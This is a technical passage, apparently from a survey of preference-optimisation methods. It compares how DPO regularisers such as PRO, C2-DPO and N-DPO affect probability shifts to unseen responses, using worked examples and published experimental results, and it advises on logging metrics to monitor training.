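The loss above corresponds to η = 2/3 and α = 2.25, which weights the three comparisons equally. Unlike the plain DPO loss, it has a minimum at a finite margin, where the preferred response's implicit reward is 0.76 above that of H and the rejected response's is 0.76 below it.

PRO's loss determines how probability is split between the pair and unseen responses, but it does not necessarily keep the pair's total near its starting value. With a small β, it can leave almost no probability for unseen responses. For pair 1 with β = 1, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has probability 0.042, the rejected one 0.005 and all unseen responses together 0.953. With β = 0.1, the same implicit rewards require much larger changes in probability, so the preferred response ends at 0.975 and the unseen total falls from 0.97 to 0.025.

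### What the PRO experiments tested

For ordinary responses, H contains nearly all the probability both before and after training, so r(H) is very close to zero. Guo and colleagues confirmed this in preliminary runs and then set r(H) to zero in every experiment they report. This removes the hyper response from the loss, leaving DPO plus a separate term that pulls each labelled response towards its own reference probability. The experiments therefore test that term, not a constraint on the total probability of unseen responses.

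The next table compares this simplified loss with C2-DPO's logarithmic penalty, using β = 0.1 and C2-DPO's λ of 0.0002. Each entry is the net weight on a response's log-probability, including DPO's contribution. A positive weight raises the response's probability.

| Δ_w | Δ_l | C2-DPO, preferred | C2-DPO, rejected | PRO, preferred | PRO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | +0.027 | −0.027 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
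| 20 | −5 | +0.002 | −0.014 | −0.030 | +0.005 |
| −10 | −30 | +0.028 | +0.004 | +0.035 | +0.033 |
| −10 | −100 | +0.044 | +0.044 | +0.023 | +0.050 |

In the last row, DPO has stopped pushing and DPO-P's push has weakened to 0.011, but both losses with a total-probability penalty still push the preferred response up. They also push up the rejected response, and PRO pushes it harder than the preferred one because it is further below its reference probability. In the second row, the preferred response has gained a lot of probability, and PRO pulls it back down. That is a drawback for a developer who wants the model to move a long way towards the preferred responses.

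The main test for drift used Pythia-6.9B, which was first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant dialogues, and then trained for one epoch on the dataset's preference pairs. Guo and colleagues tracked the average length of the model's answers because unusually long answers are a common sign that training is exploiting errors in the reward. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the answers with the dataset's preferred responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. With β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew sharply longer during training and its win rate dropped substantially. PRO's answer length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. PRO also performed consistently well for β from 0.1 down to 0.001.

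Length is an indirect measure, so longer answers don't show that a loss has failed to constrain the level of the probabilities. In the same experiment, answers also grew under KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad one at a time and does not depend on a margin between two responses. Their average length rose from 114 to 236, and KTO's win rate fell by 6.6%. Guo and colleagues suspect that KTO's gradient shrinks when a preferred response has already lost a lot of probability.

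They also trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. Each figure below is a method's best result across the values of β they tried. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Before preference training | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 8.69% | 18.36% | 20.21% |
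| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 4.29% | 19.80% | 19.56% |
| MT-Bench | 4.87 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| ARC | 51.54 | 61.77 | 61.26 |
| IFEval | 2.40 | 19.22 | 29.02 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.23 | 43.45 | 43.81 |
| GPQA | 29.02 | 32.04 | 32.59 |

PRO clearly outperforms DPO on IFEval and MT-Bench and does about as well elsewhere. The results use the best β for each method, which probably overstates the performance of both. During these Mistral runs, the probabilities of preferred responses rose at first and then fell steadily under DPO, but stayed above their starting values under PRO. The comparison did not include a supervised term or DPO-P, so it doesn't show whether PRO is better than a simpler remedy.

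An experiment with very unbalanced data shows the effect of α. The researchers discarded 99% of the good responses and trained Pythia-6.9B on the remaining data, using a version of PRO for responses labelled one at a time. With α = 2.5, the setting they used elsewhere, the model produced repeated and meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 did not fix this. Raising α to 10 increased the win rate to 35.2%, and raising it to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% achieved with the full dataset. At α = 25, the win rate fell to 52.0%. According to the paper, α sets the regulariser's maximum strength and β sets how soon it reaches that maximum, so when the optimiser mostly lowers the probability of responses, only a higher maximum can counteract it.

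### N-DPO: summing length-normalised probabilities

Im and colleagues begin with a penalty on the raw sum:

λ(log {[π_θ(y_w | x) + π_θ(y_l | x)] / [π_ref(y_w | x) + π_ref(y_l | x)]})²

This is the same as C2-DPO's identity penalty with a squared deviation, written without the log-space formula. They then replace it because, when responses are hundreds of tokens long, a difference in length or a small change per token can change the ratio enormously.

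Their method, N-DPO, uses length-normalised probabilities instead. Write q(y) for π(y | x)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in y, and P for q(y_w) + q(y_l). The penalty is

R = λ(log [P_θ/P_ref])²

N-DPO also divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the length of its response, so the full loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β[Δ_w/n_w − Δ_l/n_l]) + λ(log [P_θ/P_ref])²

P is a proxy for the pair's combined probability, but it isn't a probability and can exceed 1. For example, if tokens have a typical probability of 0.8 in one response and 0.7 in the other, P is 1.5. The pair's actual combined probability can change even when P stays constant, and the next section shows how much the two can differ for long responses.

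The gradient of the penalty is

∇R = 2λ log(P_θ/P_ref) × [(q(y_w)/P_θ) × G_w/n_w + (q(y_l)/P_θ) × G_l/n_l]

Everything in the square brackets has the same sign, so the direction of the update depends only on the sign of log(P_θ/P_ref). Training raises the probability of both responses if P has fallen below its reference value and lowers both if P has risen above it. Unlike the supervised term and DPO-P's penalty, a penalty on the total can therefore lower the probability of the preferred response, which protects unseen responses when probability is shifting from them to the pair.

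The penalty has only a small effect at the paper's settings for its Mistral model, β = 1 and λ = 0.1. Suppose displacement is severe, with typical token probabilities falling from 0.8 to 0.6 in the preferred response and from 0.7 to 0.45 in the rejected one, so that P drops by 30%. The penalty then strengthens the upward push on the preferred response by 9% and weakens the downward push on the rejected one by 7%.

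In training runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability of preferred responses fell under DPO and stayed roughly constant under N-DPO. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because N-DPO also adds length normalisation to the DPO loss, and the runs used different β values and learning rates. To isolate the penalty, Im and colleagues set λ to zero and kept the length normalisation. AlpacaEval 2 scores were somewhat lower without the penalty on all three models they tested, but this comparison measured answer quality, not the probability of preferred responses.

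They applied the same penalty to SimPO, a DPO variant whose preference loss uses length-normalised probabilities and no reference model. Preferred responses again stayed about as probable as without the penalty, while rejected ones became much less probable. P can therefore still fall when the penalty is too weak relative to the preference loss.

### Movement among the unseen responses

Keeping the pair's total probability fixed does not control how the remaining probability is divided among other responses. In the earlier four-token vocabulary, the reference model gives A 0.700, B 0.200, the preferred token C 0.090 and the rejected token D 0.010. A trained model with A at 0.050, B at 0.850, C at 0.099 and D at 0.001 satisfies the identity constraint exactly. The pair's total is still 0.1 and the preferred token has gained probability, but the model's usual answer has changed from A to B.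 The penalty would not prevent this change even if B were a harmful reply.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the hyper response does not distinguish between the unseen responses it groups together, but they give two reasons not to worry much. First, the total probability of unseen responses is fixed at the optimum, which limits how much probability any one of them can gain. Second, most unseen responses start with such low probabilities that even a moderate increase leaves them unlikely to appear. The first argument is weak because unseen responses usually hold almost all the probability, and one of them could in principle take most of it. The second applies better to gibberish than to fluent, plausible answers that the initial model already produces fairly often, which are the responses most likely to gain probability under the squeezing effect.

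PRO's full regulariser would prevent the switch from A to B, because the probabilities of A and B would have to change by the same factor. The nearest practical substitute is the version of the supervised term that trains the model to imitate samples from the initial model.

A larger β also gives some protection without any added term. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with several values of β and estimated the KL divergence from the reference model, using 32 responses sampled from the trained model for each test prompt. Larger values led to smaller divergences. They suggest that training creates little pressure to move probability to responses very different from those in the data. The divergence doesn't show which responses gained probability. They conclude that this is still unclear and call for a systematic study.

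## One preference pair under every term: where unseen responses end up

The formulas are easier to compare on a single pair. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4, and the only other possible responses have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The numbers in this section are calculated from the published losses, not measured in training runs.

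### Five end states with the same DPO loss

In each end state below, the preferred response is three times as probable as the rejected one. The margin is therefore log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 1 the DPO loss is 0.223 in every row after the first.

| End state | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen total | Δ_w | Δ_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Displaced | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.80 | −0.69 | −2.08 |
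| Strong supervised term | 0.690 | 0.230 | 0.08 | 0.83 | −0.55 |
| DPO-P just satisfied | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Sum fixed | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.56 | −0.83 |
| Product fixed | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

These rows illustrate what each term permits or favours. They don't predict where a particular run would stop, which also depends on λ, the learning rate and the length of training.

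In the DPO-P row, the preferred response is at exactly its starting probability, so the penalty is zero. But the unseen total has doubled, because all the probability the rejected response lost went to responses outside the pair. At odds of three to one, 0.60 is the highest unseen total possible without a DPO-P penalty. This limit rises towards 0.70 as training pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero.

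The supervised term has the opposite effect. At these odds, its loss is lowest when the preferred response has probability 0.75, the rejected one has 0.25 and the unseen responses have zero. The row shows a model that has moved most of the way to this minimum. If each response had an independent logit, the unseen response that started at 0.2 would end at about 0.047, and the one that started at 0.1 would end at 0.033. As in the three-response example from Liu and colleagues, both would lose probability whether or not they were good answers.

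Fixing the sum keeps the unseen total at 0.30, but the two unseen responses could still move from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.29 without changing the DPO loss or the penalty.

Holding the product of the two probabilities fixed takes 0.10 of probability from the unseen responses at these odds, and more as the margin grows. When the preferred response reaches 0.861 and the rejected one 0.139, the odds are about 6.2 to one and the unseen responses have no probability left. A larger margin is impossible with the same product, because the two probabilities would add up to more than one.

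The next table gives the value of each added term in the same five states, before it is multiplied by λ. The last two columns are the squared penalties that Asadi and colleagues use in C2-DPO.

| End state | Supervised loss | DPO-P penalty | Penalty on the product | Penalty on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 1.90 | 0.69 | 7.69 | 1.57 |
| Strong supervised term | 0.37 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
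| DPO-P just satisfied | 1.20 | 0 | 1.92 | 0.31 |
| Sum fixed | 0.64 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Product fixed | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

All four terms are highest for the displaced model. They differ on the other four states, and DPO-P's penalty is the same for each of them even though their unseen totals range from 0.08 to 0.60.

The penalty on the sum is also lopsided. It depends on the logarithm of the pair's total probability, and that total starts at 0.7 and cannot exceed 1. Moving all the unseen responses' probability to the pair would incur a penalty of only 0.13, while the penalty for displacing probability onto unseen responses has no upper limit. When the pair starts with most of the probability, this penalty does far more to keep unseen responses from gaining probability than from losing it.

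### Where plain DPO and PRO would finish

With independent logits, DPO alone would not displace this pair. Its gradient raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and does not change the unseen responses' logits. When the odds of preferred to rejected reach three to one, the preferred response has probability 0.545, the rejected one 0.182, and the unseen responses 0.182 and 0.091. Both unseen probabilities have shrunk by a factor of 0.91. The displaced row therefore requires parameters that several responses share.

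PRO, from Guo and colleagues, leads to the same totals. With β at about 1.09, its loss for one pair is lowest at probabilities of 0.545 and 0.182 for the pair and 0.273 for the unseen responses combined. The full regulariser would also require both unseen responses to shrink by the same factor, as they do under DPO with independent logits. In this example, the regulariser helps by keeping the minimum at these probabilities when responses share parameters, provided the model can represent them.

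### What changes at 300 tokens

The example gives the pair 70% of the probability, which is realistic only for very short answers. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has probability 0.5^300, or about 5 × 10^−91. If both responses in a pair are like this, the unseen responses together have probability 1 minus about 10^−90.

The next table repeats the five end states for such a pair. The margin is now 30 in every row, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss is 0.049. A typical token probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the response.

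| End state | Δ_w | Δ_l | Typical token, preferred | Typical token, rejected | Change in unseen total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | −30 | −60 | 0.452 | 0.409 | +1 × 10^−90 |
| Strong supervised term | 100 | 70 | 0.698 | 0.631 | −1 × 10^−47 |
| DPO-P just satisfied | 0 | −30 | 0.500 | 0.452 | +5 × 10^−91 |
| Sum fixed | 0.7 | −29.3 | 0.501 | 0.453 | 0 |
| Product fixed | 15 | −15 | 0.526 | 0.476 | −2 × 10^−84 |

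The values in the last column are effectively zero. To lower the total probability of unseen responses by even one percentage point, the preferred response's typical token probability would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.985, at which point the model would have nearly memorised the response.

Any probability the pair loses must go to unseen responses, but the pair had only 10^−90 to lose, which is too little to make any unseen response noticeably more common. When one does become noticeably more common, it is because training on the pair changes parameters that also determine the probabilities of other responses. Constraining the pair's total doesn't directly prevent this, since the unseen total stays at effectively 1 whether or not the constraint holds.

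### Early tokens matter more than late ones

Any long response is extremely improbable as a whole, but its first few tokens are not. If the model gives each token of the preferred response a probability of 0.5, half of its responses to the prompt differ from the preferred one at the first token, and another quarter first differ at the second. About 99.9% differ from it within ten tokens.

Suppose training changed only the next-token probabilities along the preferred response. The last 290 tokens would account for 97% of the response's log-probability, but changing their probabilities could redistribute less than 0.1% of the model's total probability. Changing the probabilities of the first few tokens could redistribute far more.

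A log-ratio for the whole response does not show this difference. If the probabilities of the first ten tokens each fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and those of the other 290 each rise from 0.5 to about 0.504, Δ_w is still zero, so DPO-P applies no penalty. But the model now chooses a different first token 60% of the time instead of 50%. The C2-DPO and PRO penalties would not change either, because they depend on the preferred response only through its total log-probability.

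Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found that tokens' log-probabilities changed very unevenly relative to the reference model. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. One such fall divides the whole response's probability by about 22,000. Three alone would produce the displaced row's Δ_w of −30.

They think this explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making preferred responses less probable. This is plausible if the affected tokens are late or unimportant. But with a fall of 10 at the first token, the model would almost stop giving answers that begin with that token.

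### The limiting form of each penalty

The table shows what each added term reduces to when responses are long. The PRO and N-DPO entries also assume that the model has not moved far from the reference. This means β times each log-ratio is below about 1 for PRO, and the average change per token is small for N-DPO.

| Term | Approximate form for long responses |
|---|---|
| Supervised term | −λ log π_θ(y_w), unchanged |
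| DPO-P penalty | λ max(0, −Δ_w) inside the sigmoid, unchanged |
| C2-DPO, product | λ(Δ_w + Δ_l)², unchanged |
| C2-DPO, sum | λΔ_w² if the preferred response is much more probable than the rejected one; λΔ_l² if it is much less probable |
| PRO | β²(Δ_w² + Δ_l²)/8, plus a constant |
| N-DPO | λ × (weighted average of Δ_w/n_w and Δ_l/n_l)² |

The first three formulas keep their form because they use only log-probabilities, but the size of the product penalty changes greatly. With the λ of 0.0002 that Asadi and colleagues used, it adds 0.0015 to the loss in the short displaced example and 1.62 in the long one. (In the code printed in their appendix, the function labelled ℓ1 squares the deviation and the one labelled ℓ2 takes its absolute value, so anyone copying it should go by the formula and ignore the label.)

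#### The sum tracks the more probable response

The logarithm of a sum is close to the logarithm of its larger part when the two parts differ greatly, as the probabilities of two long responses nearly always do. If typical token probabilities are 0.52 in one 300-token response and 0.50 in another, the first response is about 130,000 times as probable. A difference in length matters even more. At 0.5 per token, a 250-token response is about 10^15 times as probable as a 300-token one.

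If the preferred response is the more probable one under both models, the sum penalty becomes λΔ_w². It holds the preferred response at its starting probability and lets the rejected one's probability fall freely. The result is close to the DPO-P row, except that this penalty also resists a rise in the preferred response's probability.

If the rejected response is the more probable one, the penalty becomes λΔ_l² and resists the drop in that response's probability that DPO is meant to produce. Almost none of the penalty's gradient acts directly on the preferred response. In the 130,000-to-one case, a drop in the preferred response's log-probability changes the penalty by about 1/130,000 as much as the same drop in the rejected response's. The penalty still protects the preferred response somewhat if the two responses' gradients overlap.

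Besides the untuned λ, this may be one reason the product versions of C2-DPO did better than the sum versions in Asadi and colleagues' experiments.

#### PRO anchors each response separately

The implicit reward of PRO's hyper response H is

r(H) = β log {[1 − π_θ(y_w) − π_θ(y_l)] / [1 − π_ref(y_w) − π_ref(y_l)]}

For small probabilities, this is approximately β times the fall in the pair's total, so here it is around 10^−91 or smaller. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round it to zero. Its gradient is also negligible. With r(H) set to zero, the loss becomes

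L = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)) + T(βΔ_w) + T(βΔ_l)

where T(z) = −½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z), as before. The T terms anchor each response to its own reference probability. The minimum, at implicit rewards of 0.76 and −0.76, corresponds to

Δ_w = 0.76/β and Δ_l = −0.76/β

With β = 0.1, the log-ratios are 7.6 and −7.6, so in the 300-token example a typical token's probability moves only from 0.5 to 0.513 in the preferred response and to 0.488 in the dispreferred one. The anchor weakens as β falls. At β = 0.001, the smallest value Guo and colleagues tried, the formula gives Δ_w = 756, but the preferred response's log-probability starts at −208 and so can rise by at most 208. The anchor is then too weak to keep the response near its starting probability.

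The two log-ratios at the minimum add up to zero, so PRO's long-response loss has the same product there as the reference model. Close to the reference, the connection with C2-DPO is more direct. T(z) is approximately log 2 + z²/8, and

Δ_w² + Δ_l² = ½(Δ_w + Δ_l)² + ½(Δ_w − Δ_l)²

PRO's anchors are therefore roughly equivalent to C2-DPO's product penalty with λ = β²/16, plus a separate penalty on the margin. At β = 0.1, that λ is 0.0006, about three times the value Asadi and colleagues used.

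The simplification would matter for short answers. If r(H) were zero in the first example, PRO's minimum at β = 1.09 would move to the "product fixed" row, and the unseen total would fall from 0.273 to 0.20. A developer training on labels or one-word answers should therefore keep H in the loss.

PRO's full regulariser imposes a common factor C on unseen responses. For long responses at β = 0.1, C equals 1 to dozens of decimal places, so each unseen response would have to keep its reference probability. The simplified loss does not enforce this.

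#### Length-normalised sums are not totals

N-DPO replaces each response's probability with q, its typical token probability. In the 300-token example, q is 0.5 for both responses, so the sum of the two q values, P, is 1, while the responses' actual combined probability is about 10^−90.

P can stay constant while the pair's true total probability changes. If q rises to 0.55 for the preferred response and falls to 0.45 for the rejected one, P is still 1 and the penalty is zero, but the true total has grown by a factor of about 1.3 trillion.

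P and the true combined probability can also move in opposite directions. If q rises to 0.51 for the preferred response and falls to 0.40 for the rejected one, P drops by 9%, so the penalty pushes up the probability of both responses, even though their combined probability is already about 190 times what it was.

For small changes per token, log(P_θ/P_ref) is approximately a weighted average of Δ_w/n_w and Δ_l/n_l. The weights are the two responses' shares of P under the reference model. When both responses have the same length n and the same starting q, the N-DPO penalty becomes

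λ(Δ_w + Δ_l)²/(4n²)

N-DPO's penalty is again C2-DPO's product penalty, with a weight that shrinks as responses get longer. It therefore discourages the two responses from losing probability together, but it doesn't hold the total probability of unseen responses steady.

The penalty pushes a very rare token only about twice as hard as a token with probability 0.5, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π. Im and colleagues argue that the penalty acts mainly on improbable tokens, since the gradient of a log-probability has the probability in its denominator. This overstates the difference, because the numerator also shrinks with the probability. In their Llama runs, the largest falls were much smaller under N-DPO than under DPO, while the overall distribution of token changes looked similar. Length normalisation may again explain part of the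 difference between the methods.

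## Setting the weight and monitoring the run

When responses are long, none of the added terms measures how much probability shifts to unseen responses, so a falling loss does not show that a term is preventing that shift. A developer has to measure the shift separately, and needs to set up those measurements before comparing weights for the terms.

### What to log

The first step is to hold out some preference pairs and prompts from training and evaluate the initial model on them as a baseline. Evaluation must then be frequent, because displacement can change direction within a few dozen steps. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) recorded measurements every 50 steps.

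| Quantity | Measured on | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Δ_w and Δ_l, separately | Training and held-out pairs | Whether both responses are losing probability |
| Share of pairs with Δ_w below zero | Held-out pairs | Displacement that the average hides |
| Largest fall of any token, with its position and its replacement | Held-out preferred responses | Whether a few tokens cause the fall |
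| KL divergence from the reference model | The trained model's own samples | Total drift, including drift to unseen responses |
| Response length | The trained model's own samples | Padding, or failure to stop |
| Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest next tokens | Held-out prompts | Over-concentrated or overly random predictions |
| The text of the samples | Held-out prompts | Which responses have gained |

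Standard tools already record the log-ratios. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the metrics rewards/chosen, which is the average Δ_w multiplied by β, and rewards/rejected, the equivalent for rejected responses. During displacement, rewards/chosen is negative while rewards/margins, the difference between the two, keeps rising. Because these metrics are scaled by β, a rewards/chosen of −1 means an average loss of 10 units of log-probability if β = 0.1, but 100 units if β = 0.01.

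The library also logs rewards/accuracies, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward. Like the margin, this metric can be high while both responses are losing probability. An average Δ_w can also mislead, since it is zero if half the preferred responses gain 20 units and the other half lose 20.

Held-out pairs matter most when the loss includes a supervised term. That term trains directly on the preferred responses in the training set, so they can become more probable because the model is memorising them. If Δ_w rises on training pairs and falls on held-out ones, the term is not preventing displacement beyond the training pairs.

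#### Using the model's own samples

The KL divergence is the only number in the table that sums up drift over all responses. Asadi and colleagues estimated it by sampling N = 32 responses per prompt from the trained model and calculating

(1/N) × sum over samples of log [π_θ(y_i | x) / π_ref(y_i | x)]

The KL divergence estimate was then averaged over prompts. It requires samples from the trained model. The same calculation on the dataset's responses gives an average log-ratio, which is negative when those responses have lost probability, even though the true KL divergence is never negative.

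A developer can see which responses gained probability by sorting the samples used to estimate the KL by their log-ratios, which are already computed, and reading the ones at the top. The KL estimate alone doesn't show this. A log-ratio of 5 means the response is about 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Longer responses tend to have larger log-ratios, so it is best to compare samples of similar length. Reading the top samples next to samples from the reference model helps distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement.

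Thirty-two samples can easily miss a rare failure. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of the 32 contains it. A developer who knows what a bad answer would look like can check more reliably by writing out a few examples and tracking their probabilities. Calculating the exact probabilities of the first token also takes little compute, and would reveal, for instance, that refusals beginning with "I" are giving way to answers beginning with "Sure".

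Response length needs to be measured separately from the preferred response's probability. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two in either of their models (r = −0.11 and 0.20).

### A few tokens can cause most of the fall

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a large fall may come from small falls across many tokens or large falls in a few. Im and colleagues found the second pattern in their Llama run, where the log-ratios of isolated tokens fell by around 10 while the others changed much less.

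The paper's appendix gives more detail on two other models. A token counts as an outlier if its log-probability fell by more than a threshold, which was 2 in the DPO runs and somewhat higher in the N-DPO runs. The last row below is calculated from the paper's counts and averages.

| | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, N-DPO | OLMo-7B, DPO | OLMo-7B, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change per token | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
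| Share of tokens that are outliers | 4.9% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Average change of an outlier | −4.1 | −6.0 | −5.9 | −4.5 |
| Largest fall | −22.6 | −40.3 | −57.4 | −27.9 |
| Outliers' share of the total net fall | 68% | 63% | 68% | 60% |

Under DPO, fewer than 5% of tokens account for about two thirds of the net fall in the probability of preferred responses. This supports the paper's explanation of how a model can improve while these responses become much less probable.

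The table gives less support to the claim that N-DPO's penalty limits these outliers. With N-DPO, the largest fall was smaller on OLMo but almost twice as large on Mistral, and the average token lost more probability on both models. This may be partly because the learning rate was about three times as high in the N-DPO runs. The figures also combine preferred and rejected responses, and training is meant to lower the probability of rejected ones.

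Many of the outliers are ordinary tokens. In the Mistral runs, the most frequent ones that DPO and N-DPO had in common were full stops, line breaks, "the" and commas. In the OLMo run with DPO, spaces and line breaks made up 20% of outliers, and the marker that ends a response appeared 37 times. A fall in that marker's probability deserves attention, because a model that is less likely to stop where the preferred response stopped may write longer answers. (The paper's largest category for Mistral, "subword fragment", includes whole words such as "powerful" and "technology", so its breakdown by type is only approximate.)

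To judge whether such a fall matters, a developer can check where it happened and which token gained probability at that position. A shift from a comma to "and" late in a response is harmless, but a shift from one digit to another in a calculation matters, as does a change of first word that turns a refusal into an agreement. A sequence log-ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, so if the developer raises λ until Δ_w stops falling, the added term may act mostly on punctuation.

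### Entropy and probability mass

Shi and colleagues studied how far the preferred response's probability should be allowed to fall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and the 35-billion-parameter Command R using DPO, IPO (a variant with a squared loss targeting a fixed margin) and a hinge loss, with six settings of each method's main parameter. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo.

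The best results tended to come from models in the middle of the range, rather than from those that gave preferred responses the highest probability or had the largest gap between preferred and rejected responses. A curve with a peak fitted the relation between preferred-response probability and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. Models with somewhat lower preferred-response probability gave more varied answers, while those with higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall, so the best weight probably depends on the task.

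They propose two signs that the fall has gone too far. Both use the ten likeliest next tokens at each position.

The first sign is a drop in the entropy of those ten tokens after an initial rise. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the tokens, and it is highest when they are equally likely. If the model has two tokens to choose from and the probability of the preferred one falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 and then returns to 0.72. The model's answers become more varied in the first half of that change, and the other token becomes more likely in the second. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to drop at the same point as win probability. The drop also fits the squeezing effect, in which probability collects on whichever token the model already ranked highest.

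Falling entropy is a warning only if preferred responses are losing probability at the same time. If the preferred token in the example rose from 0.5 to 0.8, entropy would fall by the same amount. A strong supervised term can raise the preferred token's probability in this way, so the entropy curve should be read alongside Δ_w.

The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. It appeared in the hinge-loss runs, where entropy kept rising but the answers got worse. Probability was shifting to unlikely tokens, which can make a model produce random text or switch languages mid-answer. Even a small shift matters over a long response. If the top ten tokens' total falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the expected number of tokens from outside the top ten in a 300-token response rises from three to nine. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens hide some of this, so it is better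 to measure the raw probabilities.

Both signs are more useful as trends than as thresholds. The paper's formula uses base-2 logarithms, so the maximum for ten tokens is 3.3 bits, but a footnote gives it as 1. It is best to rescale the ten probabilities to sum to one before computing the entropy, so that probability moving to other tokens doesn't affect both measurements. The learning rates in these experiments were 5 × 10^−6 and 10^−5, several times those in most of the other studies in this section, so a run with a lower learning rate may never reach either turning point.

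Shi and colleagues also added a supervised term to DPO, testing four weights at each of three values of β. When the term barely changed the probability of preferred responses, it also barely changed win probability, but raising the probability of preferred responses did not always improve the model. They suggest using entropy and probability mass to decide when to stop training and to adjust the supervised weight during training.

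### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

A published weight λ for the supervised term is hard to interpret unless you know how the code computes the loss. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, but many implementations divide this sum by the number of tokens, which makes the same λ 300 times weaker for a 300-token response.

The standard DPO loss uses sums. At the first step it pushes the preferred response's log-probability up with weight β/2, so the supervised term's push, as a fraction of DPO's, is

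2λ/β if the supervised loss is a sum

2λ/(βn) if it is an average over n tokens

The first logged value of the supervised loss usually shows whether a script sums the loss over tokens or averages it. If tokens have a typical probability of 0.5, the loss for a 300-token response, before multiplying by λ, is 208 as a sum and 0.69 as an average.

There are also two ways to average over tokens. Averaging within each response first weights all responses equally, so a token in a 50-token response counts six times as much as one in a 300-token response. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch weights every token equally, so longer responses have more influence.

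The choice also affects the penalties. C2-DPO squares the sum of the two log-ratios, so switching to per-token averages would divide its penalty by the square of the response length. For 300-token responses, the paper's λ of 0.0002 would have to become 18 to have the same effect. DPO-P is less sensitive because its penalty and margin contain the same kind of log-ratio, so length normalisation changes both together.

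### Published sweeps and what they imply

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with supervised weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They chose 0.03, which gave the best AlpacaEval 2 result.

They stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and they wanted it to regularise training without dominating it. Their supervised loss must be an average, although their printed formula uses the full log-probability, because the DPO loss always starts at 0.69 and half of a summed loss would be around 100.

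Terms with equal losses can still push the model by different amounts. The next table compares several settings on the same scale, assuming 300-token responses. The β of 0.01 for the sweep comes from the paper's DPO run with the same agreement rate.

| Setting | β | Supervised loss | Supervised push as a share of DPO's first push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' Zephyr setting, λ = 0.005β | any | Sum | 1% |
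| Best weight in the sweep, λ = 0.03 | 0.01 | Average | 2% |
| Highest weight in the sweep, λ = 0.5 | 0.01 | Average | 33% |
| λ = 1 | 0.1 | Average | 7% |
| λ = 1 | 0.1 | Sum | 2,000% |

The two tuned weights differ greatly in value but have almost the same effect. Both give the supervised term a gradient 1% to 2% the size of DPO's initial gradient, and the term's share grows as the DPO gradient shrinks. These results suggest a starting point, but two results on similar chat data are not enough to establish a rule. The last two rows show how much damage a wrong guess about the averaging can do.

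The comparison after the sweep shows a small benefit. The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs where the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, without reference to the initial model.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with supervised term, λ = 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
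| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

HyPO, the paper's own method, changes the DPO loss for pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. For these pairs, it treats the reference model as if it gave both responses equal probability. Without this change, the DPO gradient can shrink while the model being trained still assigns the rejected response more probability.

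The supervised term raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.8 points but left the raw win rate unchanged, so it probably made answers shorter rather than more convincing. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the term's weight on the same benchmark. They did not report how the probability of the preferred responses changed, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the term prevented displacement. The agreement rate is no substitute, because it also depends on which response is longer.

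For N-DPO, Im and colleagues tried λ values of 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, together with several values of β and the learning rate. They chose a λ of 0.1 for Mistral, 0.025 for Llama and 0.05 for OLMo. As λ rose from 0.025 to 0.1, the Llama model continued to rank about 79% of pairs correctly, while its average reward margin fell from 3.30 to 3.05. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to λ, but it could equally mean that the penalty is weak throughout the range. The best value for Mistral was also the highest they tried.

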